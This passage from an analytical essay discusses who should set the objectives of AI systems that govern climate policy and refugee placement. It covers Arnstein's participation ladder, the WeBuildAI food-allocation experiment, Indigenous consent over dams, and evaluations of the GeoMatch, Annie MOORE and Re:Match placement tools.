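| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic | Arguably L1 |
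| Collective alignment | More than 1,000 people from several countries | OpenAI | L1 |
| Habermas Machine | More than 5,000 people in Britain | Nobody, as no decision followed | None |

### Can a company democratise anything?

Suppose a company offered to build the climate-governing AI and let a world assembly choose its objective. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that companies lack the authority to make AI governance democratic. They distinguish *democratic agents*, which others have authorised to decide on their behalf, from *agents of democracy*, which only strengthen democratic values such as openness and accountability.

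Citizens can grant authority directly, as when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, through a body they have elected. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private organisation, monitors compliance with the laws of war because states gave it that task in the Geneva Conventions. Technology companies have expertise and market power, but nobody has authorised them to decide for the public. A company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would still lack authority, because its power would not come from such authorisation. Erman and Furendal allow that companies may become agents of democracy, provided their commitments are more than an attempt to win customers' trust.

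Ovadya and colleagues respond to a related objection, that governments should simply regulate, by arguing that companies can act faster and know their systems better, that some governments are themselves undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders while national laws do not. All this may be true. Several of these authors build or promote public processes for a living, or work for Meta. But experts have long offered speed and knowledge in place of a right to rule, so Estlund's question about who made them boss applies to companies too.

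A better reply is that an institution doesn't need democratic authority to give power away. In November 1976, the unelected parliament Spain had inherited from Franco's dictatorship helped to make the country a democracy by voting for a law that led to an elected parliament replacing it. Similarly, a company that already controls an AI could hand decisions about it to people with a better claim to make them, and it seems odd to say that the company would have contributed nothing.

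In the Spanish case, the old parliament gave up control of the whole state, and voters approved the law in a referendum. A company that picks the participants, writes the questions and keeps a veto has given up far less. The reply is therefore a defense of something like L5, but the companies have so far offered L1. A forum made up only of Americans might be enough for a product that people can stop using, but the herder who has never heard of the company would also live under its climate policy.

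### From a hundred people to eight billion

A global assembly can be accurate without hearing from everyone, because the reliability of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members preferred a low discount rate, the share among all the world's people, had they gone through the same discussions, could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. With 1,000 members, the range would shrink to 57–63%. The 2021 organisers hoped to draw 1,000 points in future, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. The cost would be large for a charity but trivial for a system that directs the world's climate spending.

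A larger budget doesn't reduce other obstacles. Members in 2021 lost connections and electricity, depended on translators of uneven quality, and in some places faced danger if they travelled in the evening. A more serious problem is that people living in a dictatorship may not feel free to contradict the government's climate policy in front of a host and a translator. Recruiting more people would not correct the resulting bias in their answers.

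AI could let far more people take part directly. In *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, Chowdhury proposes using language models to summarise arguments and map disagreements among large groups, while people still make the decisions. He points to a Stanford platform whose automated moderator has run discussions with hundreds of participants, including forums in Taiwan on AI. He also warns that such tools could concentrate power further without public standards for who owns and runs them.

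Expanding from hundreds of participants to billions would mean summarising summaries, which can erase minority views. Imagine that people discuss in groups of five, each group adopts its majority's view, and five groups then combine their statements by the same rule. A view that 30% of people hold will win in about 16% of the first groups. It survives in about 3% of the statements after the second round and in fewer than one in 2,000 after the third. Reaching 8 billion people would take about 15 rounds. A careful system could preserve dissent between rounds, as the Habermas Machine was meant to do within a single group, but few participants could check whether it had.

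Random samples avoid that problem, but they leave nearly everyone out. A person who wasn't drawn has no more control over an assembly of strangers than over a panel of economists, and in 2021 even most civil society groups did not know the Global Assembly was happening. Ireland addressed this with a referendum when it reconsidered its ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens studied the question and recommended change, parliament drafted a proposal, and two-thirds of voters approved it in 2018. A world assembly could likewise draft an objective for others to ratify. But there is no world electorate to vote on it, so governments would have to ratify it, including those that never voted on the Global Assembly's declaration.

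## What affected communities can decide about the objective

A lottery that gives one seat to every 80 million people will hardly ever pick anyone from a particular valley or atoll. An affected community, meaning a group that shares a place or way of life and is hit unusually hard by climate harm or climate policy, needs some other way to influence the objective. Such a community usually comments on plans that others have drawn up. Helping to write the objective gives it more influence, because the objective determines which plans anyone sees.

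### Six ways into an objective

Suppose a climate-governing AI is looking for places to build hydroelectric dams to replace coal plants. One candidate is a valley where 2,000 people farm and fish. They could take part in six decisions.

The earliest decision communities can make is which harms count. If the builders list lost houses and farmland but not lost fishing, the AI treats the fishing as worthless. Outsiders often misjudge what people need. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a wage cheque. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions.

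Somebody then has to choose an indicator for each harm, which is what the system measures to track it. For fishing, the indicator could be tonnes of fish caught or the number of families who live by fishing. A commercial fish farm on the new reservoir could keep the tonnage high even after no families lived by fishing.

The weights in the objective determine how much of one loss the AI will accept to avoid another. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a funding scheme in which a citizens' committee defined the kinds of impact it cared about, and these became parameters in the algorithm that chose which projects to fund. Participants then got receipts showing how the algorithm had spent their virtual budgets.

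A community can also set limits that the AI may not trade away. The Carrier Sekani First Nations in British Columbia have a water policy under which the waters in their territories should remain "substantially unaltered" in quality and flow, with the strictest protection for waters of high cultural or ecological significance.

The last two decisions are choosing among the finished plans and stopping the project. Residents who only choose among the plans may find that every plan is for a dam. Stopping the project could mean refusing a dam or refusing to let the AI decide about the valley at all. *Power to the People?* (2022) counts abstaining as a possible form of participation.

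A community of 2,000 people will have little influence on a weight that applies to the whole world, just as Tuvalu's votes would hardly count in a world election. But even one person can name a harm that everyone else has missed. Limits and refusals can also work for a small community, as long as they concern its own land.

### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US government programme for poor neighbourhoods. She ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens had over the result:

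| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put citizens on committees to win their support | Residents endorse a welfare centre without learning that it will only refer them to the old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the citizens as the problem | A father whose baby died after a hospital sent it home gets an invitation to childcare classes |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plan | In Providence, an official uses technical talk about land costs to defend four playgrounds for a white district and two for a black one |
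| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but promise nothing | In New Haven, officials ask a crowd to raise their hands if they favour a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise or hold a few seats, and officials decide | Officials appoint a few poor residents to a board that can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | A residents' group in Philadelphia holds five of eleven seats and can hold up plans until the two sides agree |
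| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have the main say over a plan | Residents in New Haven hold 11 of 21 seats and control $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Farmers in Alabama elect the board of their own marketing cooperative |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Holding many well-attended meetings is still consultation, a form of tokenism, if officials can ignore what they hear. Ovadya and colleagues' scale starts at zero, where the authority decides alone. Arnstein's lowest rungs are arguably worse than that, because officials use citizens' presence to defend a decision those citizens did not make.

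Officials rarely gave up power voluntarily. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. City councils kept a final veto in every city.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a deliberately provocative simplification, and her examples don't show that higher rungs lead to better decisions. A community can also be on different rungs for different decisions. The valley's residents might fully control where a new fish market goes, while the AI's operators only consult them about the dam.

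### How a food charity let its users vote

An experiment in Pittsburgh let people help set weights directly. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its employees chose a recipient for each donation, often the most convenient one, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food where need was greatest could mean longer drives, because donors were often in wealthier areas.

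The researchers began with factors people had mentioned in earlier interviews. They kept eight that came up often and had reliable data, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. This excluded anything that mattered to people but that nobody had measured.

Next, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. It then scored any recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand and compared them with the learned model. Ten of them said the learned model represented them better, and the other five chose their own rules.

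One employee had two models of her views. The one built from her handwritten rules favoured poor areas, while the one learned from her choices between pairs of options gave more weight to travel time. She picked the learned model because it was closer to what she thought mattered in practice. Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast posed a similar problem, but here the employee herself decided which model represented her view.

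For each donation, all 23 models ranked the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The participants had also proposed how much voting power each group should have. Lee and colleagues averaged the proposals and split each group's share equally among its models:

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
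| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Each staff member had about five times as much influence as a worker at a food pantry. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave the staff the largest share of influence, because they ran the operation and knew it best. This arrangement is closer to rule by the most knowledgeable than to influence in proportion to how much people are affected.

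The software showed an employee the top 12 organisations, with an explanation of how each group had ranked them, and the employee chose one. Most participants wanted a person to make the final decision. But leaving the choice to an employee meant that the donors, recipients and volunteers were only advising, which Arnstein would probably have called placation.

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of them, up from 5% when employees chose. The median poverty rate where the food went rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

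No volunteer had to accept any of these trips, so the test can't show how the system would work in practice. It also compared the voting models with busy employees and random choice, but not with an algorithm written by experts alone. We therefore can't tell whether participation improved the allocation or any sensible algorithm would have done as well.

The exercise changed some opinions. One employee found that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

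The people who ate the food had no models of their own. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for these recipients and Lee and colleagues thought the recipients knew too little about how the charity worked. The second reason is weak, since Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) lists making decisions about a programme as one way its clients can take part. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later. If a climate AI were designed like their first version, an energy ministry might speak for the people in the valley.

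### When residents define what a river is for

A planner writing for the Global Water Partnership recalls that people often rejected good technical models of water systems. Sometimes they could not understand how the models worked, but more often they opposed the values of the people who had built them. Water planners have therefore experimented with involving residents earlier.

On the Bridge River in British Columbia, for example, residents helped define an indicator for something that seemed impossible to measure. The river runs through the territory of the St'át'imc, an Indigenous people, and a dam owned by the power company BC Hydro had left part of it largely dry. Planning began in 1999 to decide how much water the company should release, and releasing more would mean generating less electricity.

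St'át'imc participants wanted the plan to account for the river's spiritual and cultural quality. In a 2013 article, Failing, Gregory and Higgins describe how the participants and analysts broke this quality down into the river's sound, its smell, its movement and people's contact with the water. Observers could then compare different flows without putting a dollar value on any of them. BC Hydro's *Bridge River Water Use Plan* lists a study of spiritual and cultural value alongside its studies of salmon and erosion.

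The process was slow, and the province kept the final decision. A committee made recommendations in 2003, and the St'át'imc made more in 2009 and 2010. BC Hydro's *Bridge River Power Development* (2011) reflects both, but it covers how to operate the dams, not whether they should be there.

Other projects have involved residents at different stages. In *Case Study of Collaborative Modeling in an Indigenous Community*, McDonald, Bradford and colleagues (2022) built a computer model with residents of a reserve and used it to run three simulations the community had requested. In Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment, researchers interviewed residents about their values, then themselves adjusted the indicators in an existing water model. According to the New Mexico Office of the State Engineer's *Community Involvement*, a regional water plan in New Mexico began with a 15-member citizens' committee,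 but its role was advisory.

### Control while an AI is being built

A community may also care about other choices involved in an AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists points at which people could exercise collective control, from the decision to build a system to its behaviour in use. In between, developers choose the training data, the people who label it, the type of model and the tests it must pass. For example, if the training data for the dam planner came only from rivers without salmon, its forecasts for the valley might be bad even with good weights.

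Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people agree before development on the standards a system must meet, and decide afterwards whether it has met them. They also want separate permission for each use, so a community that lets an AI issue flood warnings would have to agree again before the AI could choose dam sites.

For numerical standards, they suggest rules based on the median, which resists exaggeration here as it did with the cooling target. Suppose five communities say that a dam may reduce their river's flow by at most 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. A dam that reduced the flow by 10%, the median, would still break the first community's limit. Medians therefore suit standards on which people can compromise, but not limits that a community refuses to trade away.

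Their article is conceptual and doesn't test any of these procedures. Experiments in building AI collectively don't necessarily give contributors control over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems made of parts from many contributors, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves.

### Is consent a veto?

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, gives Indigenous peoples a stronger claim than a right to be consulted. It uses the standard of *free, prior and informed consent*. Consent is free if nobody coerces or manipulates the people giving it, prior if they give it before the decision and have time to consider it, and informed if they know what the project would do.

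Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Article 19 applies similar wording to laws and administrative measures. The declaration has stricter rules on storing hazardous materials on Indigenous peoples' lands and moving people from those lands, forbidding states to do either without consent.

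The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says states shall consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent, but there is a dispute over whether a people can veto a decision by refusing. Governments that deny there is a veto argue that the phrase describes the aim of the talks and doesn't guarantee their result. Supporters of a veto answer that asking for consent means little if the state can ignore a refusal. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, though Canada and some other states have passed laws to put it into effect.

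In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, held that Indigenous peoples have no general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against proceeding with a measure without their consent. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, applying a regional treaty, had ruled that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

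Anaya's position works well for a dam that would flood a people's valley. It is harder to apply to a world emissions limit, which affects every Indigenous people, because vetoes protect the status quo. Consent therefore suits decisions about what an AI may do on a people's territory better than decisions about the global limit.

The valley's non-Indigenous farmers would have no equivalent right under the Declaration, even if they lost the same fields. This difference is defensible because Indigenous peoples' claims also rest on self-determination and on a history of losing land without their consent. But the farmers' lack of an equivalent right is a good reason to give them other protection.

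### The spring that is not for sale

Suppose an Indigenous community in the valley holds ceremonies at a spring that the dam would flood. The next-best site would cost $300 million more. The AI's builders ask the community how much the spring is worth, and its members refuse to name a price.

The builders could estimate a value for the spring anyway. If they ask what people would pay to save it, and 2,000 people each say $1,000, the total is $2 million and the dam goes ahead. That figure mostly reflects how little money the community has. If they instead ask how much compensation people would accept for losing the spring, many will refuse to answer, and analysts often exclude such refusals as "protest" responses.

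A spring with no value in the objective counts for nothing, which is the best argument for giving it a price. A builder could enter $400 million on the community's behalf, and that would save the spring this time. But the AI would flood it as soon as a dam there saved $500 million, even though the community never agreed to sell at any price. People can sincerely refuse to sell even when they need the money. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the loss of the Black Hills, and they have refused to take it because they want the land.

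Alternatively, the builders could rule out flooding the spring, using the same kind of constraint as a right to a habitable homeland. The AI would then spend at least $300 million to protect the spring, and economists may object that this also puts a price on it. But the amount the AI would spend doesn't describe what the community believes, just as someone's refusal to sell their vote for $100 doesn't show that they would sell it for more.

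A rule to protect the spring is hard to word. A ban on flooding it would still allow a road beside it or a diversion of the stream that feeds it. If the rule says the spring must keep flowing, it might be impossible to meet if warming dries the spring up. Measurable standards can help, and the Government of British Columbia has published water quality objectives for one watershed that are meant to support First Nations' cultural values. But meeting water quality objectives wouldn't keep a place sacred if tourists surrounded it.

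The third option is to leave the valley outside the AI's mandate. The AI would treat it as closed, and anyone who wanted to build there would have to ask the community, which would judge the plan. Under a constraint, the AI's operators judge whether a plan breaks the rule, and they may be able to delete the rule.

Closing an area also lets a community keep more secret. A constraint may require the community to reveal where the spring is and what would harm it, but a closed area can be much larger than the site, and the community doesn't have to explain why it is closed. This matters to people who control how others use their knowledge. For instance, the St’át’imc Chiefs Council (2018) states that the nation, its Elders and its knowledge holders keep the intellectual property rights in the oral histories and cultural information they shared for a report on their law.

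Closing the valley to the AI doesn't keep out the effects of its decisions elsewhere. A dam upstream could still dry up the spring, and if the objective ignored the valley, the AI would have no reason to avoid this. The safest arrangement closes the valley to the AI's projects and also limits the harm that its other projects may do there. The closed area may have to be large. According to CICADA, the 2004 St'át'imc land use plan includes cultural protection sites across much of their territory.

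At $5 million per death avoided, the extra $300 million spent to protect the spring could have prevented 60 deaths among other people. The community can fairly reply that the users of the electricity should pay, and that nobody had promised to spend the money on saving lives. The reply is weaker if the alternative to this dam is no dam and the coal plant keeps running.

### Who does the work, and who speaks

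Taking part takes time. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that the person surveying her earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, but 8 of the 23 models came from people who left after the early sessions because their jobs or schedules changed. The Philadelphia residents' group had a better arrangement. The city gave it more than $20,000 a month, which covered $7 a meeting for its leaders and the salaries of its own planners and organisers.

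*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests paying contributors according to how much they improve a system's results, measured by the Shapley value, which averages the difference a contributor makes over every order in which the contributors could join. If the system is judged by profit from dams, a community that proves a dam would be a mistake might earn nothing. Hourly pay avoids that problem, as long as people get it whether or not they agree with the project.

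Officials can still use paid participation as cover for a decision they have already made. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results may tire people out. Bachmann and colleagues' work suggests a check that is unusually easy with an AI, in which operators run the same decision with and without a community's input and count how often the result changes. If the result never changes over a thousand decisions, the community has probably had no influence. But a change doesn't prove that the community got what it wanted, so communities should also be free to withdraw publicly.

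A community's spokespeople may not represent all its members. In many Model Cities programmes, the residents who took part were more upwardly mobile than their neighbours, and a government study found that their agreement was unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young or the poorest. Arnstein's remedy was an organised local base that could hold its leaders to account, such as Philadelphia's federation of neighbourhood organisations.

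Sometimes a community disagrees about who its leaders are. All 20 elected First Nation governments along the route of Canada's Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with the company, while hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en opposed the pipeline and claimed authority over the land. In a similar dispute, an AI's operators could easily find someone willing to consent. It is better to let the community decide who may consent, and to treat consent as missing until it does, even though this gives each faction the power to delay.

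Disagreement about values is easier to handle than disagreement about authority, because a system can keep individual views separate. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants drew maps of how an algorithm was governed, and the researchers merged the maps, using colours to show what each group had added. Keeping views separate works for a map, but not for a decision such as whether to dam a valley, where only one option can be carried out.

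Two communities can also set limits that no proposed plan satisfies, for example if the alternative dam site contains another people's graves. Bachmann and colleagues discuss fairness over a series of decisions, in which a group that loses now gets more influence later. This is reasonable for food donations, where a group that misses one delivery can receive the next. It offers little to people whose graves are under a reservoir, so the operators would first have to look for a plan that needs neither site, even if it produces less electricity.

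## Algorithms that decide where refugees live

When every plan floods some people's homes, someone has to decide where those people will go. Several governments and charities use software for *refugee placement*, which means choosing the town or region within a country where an admitted refugee will live. No AI makes that decision for people displaced by climate change. The existing tools place individuals and families, and they don't address the problems of moving a whole community together. They are still the nearest working examples, because each tool's objective involves moral choices and someone can refuse its recommendations.

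### How GeoMatch works

Where refugees first live can affect their chances of having work for years afterwards, yet officials have often ignored this. Switzerland assigns asylum seekers to its 26 cantons, or regions, largely by lottery and in proportion to population. American agencies mostly sent refugees who had no relatives in the country wherever a local office had room. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed a new method in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. It became GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich.

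GeoMatch first predicts each person's chance of finding work in each place. The researchers fit a separate model for every location, using records of whether earlier refugees there found a job, along with traits such as their age, sex, language and country of origin. Separate models can capture how a trait helps more in some places than in others. In the Swiss data, for example, speaking French helped refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

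Because families move together, the software then combines its members' chances into one score. The 2018 version used the chance that at least one person finds work, which for two adults with chances *a* and *b* is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The Swiss government later asked for the average chance instead. For some couples, the two scores favour different towns:

| | First adult | Second adult | At least one works | Average |
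|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.275 |
| Town 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

A second job in the family adds nothing to the first score. Whether it should is a moral choice, even though it looks like a technical detail.

Finally, the software assigns families to places so that the total score is as high as possible and no place exceeds its capacity. Take three towns with room for one family each, and these chances of a job:

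| | Town X | Town Y | Town Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Family B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Family C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Of the six possible assignments, the best sends A to Y, B to X and C to Z, for a total of 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.5 expected jobs. A lottery would average about 1.23. Family A doesn't get X, its best town, because B would lose far more by going elsewhere.

### Why a backtest is not a trial

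Bansak and colleagues first tried the method with a backtest, which uses old records to estimate what a new method would have achieved. They trained their American models on refugees who had arrived since 2011, then reassigned 919 people who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and could have gone anywhere. About 34% of these people had found work within 90 days. Under the new assignment, the models predicted 48%, a relative gain of about 41%. For 888 people who had arrived in Switzerland in 2013, predicted employment in the third year rose from 15% to 26%, a relative gain of 73%.

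These tests didn't relocate anyone. If a refugee went to Denver in 2016, no record shows whether she would have found work in Atlanta, so the researchers had to predict it. They therefore used the same models to choose the assignments and to estimate how well those assignments would do.

This can make a useless method look good. Suppose a woman's true chance of finding a job is 0.4 in every town, but the models predict 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for three of them. The software sends her to the third town, and the backtest shows a 25% gain that doesn't exist. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

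In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) tested how large the error could be by simulating a refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than a lottery. The 2018 method still estimated gains of around 60%. Using one set of models to choose assignments and another to check them doesn't reliably solve the problem, since both sets may be wrong in the same direction.

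The GeoMatch team replied with a different kind of check. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) looked at refugees whom the American agency had happened to send where GeoMatch would have sent them, and gave more weight to those in rarely used places. In the basic version, three estimates put the gain at between 10 and 14 percentage points, close to the 13 points estimated from the models alone. This makes it more likely that the original gain was real, but the margins of error were wide, and for two of the three estimates they included zero.

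Even a perfect correction for the winner's curse would not account for other problems that can arise when a government uses the software. Officials may ignore its recommendations, the economy may change, and refugees it sends to the same place may compete for the same jobs.

### The Swiss trial

The 2018 paper called for a randomised trial, and the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration ran one from January 2020 to June 2023. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, a preprint (a paper released before a journal has accepted it).

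For each case (a family or a person alone), the software randomly showed the placement officer either GeoMatch's choice of canton or one drawn by lottery. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which it was. Both halves of the trial had the same quotas for each canton and group of nationalities, so GeoMatch could raise employment only by changing which people went to which canton, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

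The main results for 2,000 cases were:

| Outcome | With the lottery | Gain with GeoMatch, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022–23 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Any adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| Any adult had one job for at least six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
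| Any adult ever in work | 60.9% | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The researchers chose the outcome in the first row as their main one before they received any employment data. The gain there is modest, and its interval only just excludes zero. They had not planned the analyses in the second, third and fourth rows, so those deserve a little less trust. The gain in individual employment after three years, the measure closest to the 2018 backtest, was 4.6 points, compared with the 11 points the backtest had predicted.

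Bansak and colleagues give several reasons for the shortfall. The models had no information about education, work experience or knowledge of local languages. The quotas also stopped GeoMatch from sending more members of a nationality to places where they tend to do well. An unrestricted system might therefore do better, though only another trial could show by how much.

The pandemic also affected the results, with no detectable gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021. GeoMatch still sent them to cantons it ranked highly, but the rankings were poor predictors of where they would find work because the models were trained on data from an economy without lockdowns. The state retrained the models about every three months, but the new data could not include three-year outcomes for people who had arrived less than three years earlier. Software that placed people displaced by climate change would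 have the same difficulty if heat or floods were changing the places in its training data.

The researchers assume that running the tool costs 50 Swiss francs per adult, and they value each extra month of work at 1,950 francs in lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions. On these assumptions, the state gains a net 1,300 francs or so per adult over three years. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023) quotes the Swiss justice minister, Beat Jans, who similarly argues for the tool on the grounds that having more refugees in work would lower welfare costs.

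The trial did not measure whether refugees liked where they lived, and officials consider preferences only for narrow legal reasons such as close family ties or health. About 5% of the lottery cases had a member who moved to another canton, but Swiss law restricts such moves, so the low figure doesn't show that people were content. An ethics board at Stanford waived the consent requirement because placement was already routine and the study used administrative records. The waiver is defensible for the trial, since these refugees would have had no choice of canton without the trial either, but it is a poor precedent for a system that is supposed to give people a say.

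### Officers who almost never say no

Placement officers could reject any recommendation, so GeoMatch's role is formally advisory. They accepted 96.5% of its recommendations and 97.3% of recommendations drawn by lottery, which looked the same on their screens.

The officers' acceptance is therefore no evidence that GeoMatch's recommendations were good. They normally worked from files without meeting anyone, and the trial excluded people who had to go to a particular canton, so they seldom had a reason to object. But when officials almost always follow a tool's advice, they have in effect delegated the decision to it, as happened with the Polish employment system.

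Officials' power to override the software is useful only if they have information it lacks. An officer who has interviewed a family might know that the mother cares for a cousin in Basel. The 2018 paper suggested that software could offer several places and let the officer choose, which would at least require a decision. Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* describes a version of GeoMatch at Global Refuge, an American resettlement agency, where staff consider medical needs, languages and local services. That version, launched in 2023, initially helped to balance the number of arrivals between offices, and the agency planned to add employment predictions later. A refugee therefore can't tell from the name GeoMatch what the software is being used to optimize.

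### Annie MOORE and the families still to come

The American agency HIAS began using another tool, Annie MOORE, in 2017. It aims to maximize the number of refugees who find work soon after they arrive. According to *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021), its designers deliberately gave staff considerable freedom to adjust the final recommendations.

"Soon" means within 90 days, because the US government judges resettlement agencies by employment at 90 days and the agencies collect that data carefully. A nurse who spends those 90 days studying for an American licence counts the same as someone who has stopped looking for work. A longer period would be fairer to her, but the agency would have to keep track of people for years.

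Families also arrive over time, so some must be placed before others arrive. The first version of Annie optimized each week's placements without accounting for later arrivals. If family A from the example arrives first, that method sends it to X, and the three families get at most 1.3 expected jobs instead of 1.5.

In *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), Ahani, Gölz and colleagues changed Annie to estimate who is likely to arrive later and to save a place when a future family would probably gain more from it. In tests on data from 2014 to 2019, the new version achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of all arrivals, compared with around 90% for the old one. These percentages assume Annie's predictions are correct, so they show that the new version solves the mathematical problem well, not that more people found jobs.

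The improvement also makes the decision harder to explain to family A, which now loses its best town to a family that hasn't arrived and may never come. Most people would accept this if it were done openly and the expected benefit were large, but someone still has to decide how large the benefit must be.

### Re:Match and the right to refuse

The German pilot project Re:Match built its objective from refugees' own preferences. In 2023 it moved 78 people from Ukraine (34 households) from Poland to six German towns and cities. *From Arrival to Belonging* (Celeste, Ertl and colleagues, 2024) reports a second phase with another 59 people in 2024.

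*Re:Match* (Smith, Celeste and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. Participants ranked the importance of 16 things, including job training, childcare, a Ukrainian community and the size of the city. The software ruled out places without suitable housing, scored the rest for each household by its own ranking, and chose the assignment with the best overall result. Households had a week to accept or refuse.

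| | GeoMatch in the Swiss trial | Annie MOORE | Re:Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it maximises | Share of months in work over three years | Number of people in work soon after arrival | Fit with what each household says it wants |
| Where refugees' wishes come in | Narrow legal exceptions | Families with relatives or other ties go near them | They set the weights |
| Who can refuse a placement | An official | Agency staff | The household |

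Almost all the refugees ranked finding private housing quickly as a high priority, but only half of those who did went to a city where that was likely. Of those who most wanted a city of a certain size, 65% got one. Of the households that received an offer, 42% withdrew, mostly because of unrelated emergencies. These families were already safe in Poland, and the researchers expect people in camps to refuse less often. Fewer refusals might mean that the service was better or only that people had nowhere else to go.

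Preferences also changed when people learned more. Nearly half of the participants first asked for a large city, often because they assumed small German towns lacked services. Staff explained that trains were good and housing might be easier to find. This information was useful, but the staff also needed to fill places in small towns, so a larger programme would do well to have somebody independent provide it.

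A year later, 63% of the 32 adults who answered a survey still thought their city was a good match, and 88% thought joining had been a good decision, according to Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025). Only about one in eight had a job, and more than half were in full-time language classes. Most of them would probably have counted as failures under Annie's 90-day measure.

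The survey can't show that matching caused the satisfaction, because it had no comparison group, the participants had volunteered, and the organisations that ran the project also evaluated it. A related project in Germany, Match'In, matched asylum seekers with municipalities, and FAU's *"Match'In" Pilot Project* (2025) reports that these matches fitted people better than mostly random allocation. But nobody has yet tested a preference-based system as rigorously as the Swiss tested GeoMatch. Migration Policy Institute's *Why Matching Matters* makes the same point about the evidence and adds that most government programmes overlook what refugees want.

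### Who may overrule two families for 0.3 of a job?

Suppose that, in the example, family A wants to live in Y, B in Z and C in X. Granting all three wishes would give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2 expected jobs, which is 0.3 fewer than GeoMatch's assignment. Both assignments place A in Y, but GeoMatch's goes against the preferences of B and C.

The 0.3 is the net of a gain for B and a loss for C. GeoMatch raises B's chance of a job from 0.3 to 0.7, and B may or may not think that is worth living in a town it didn't choose. To make this possible, GeoMatch sends family C away from the town C wants, which lowers C's chance of a job from 0.4 to 0.3.

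A government could include the families' wishes by adding a bonus of *v* expected jobs to an assignment's score for each first choice it grants. GeoMatch's assignment then scores 1.5 + *v*, and the families' own choices score 1.2 + 3*v*, which is higher if *v* is above 0.15. Like the river town's *w*, *v* is a value parameter, and leaving preferences out of the tool amounts to setting it to zero.

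The government has some claim to set it. Taxpayers support refugees who don't find work, and 0.3 of a job is worth about 585 francs a month by the Swiss estimate. Towns also have limited housing and school places, so somebody has to stop too many refugees from choosing Zurich. Refugees may also know little about the places on offer.

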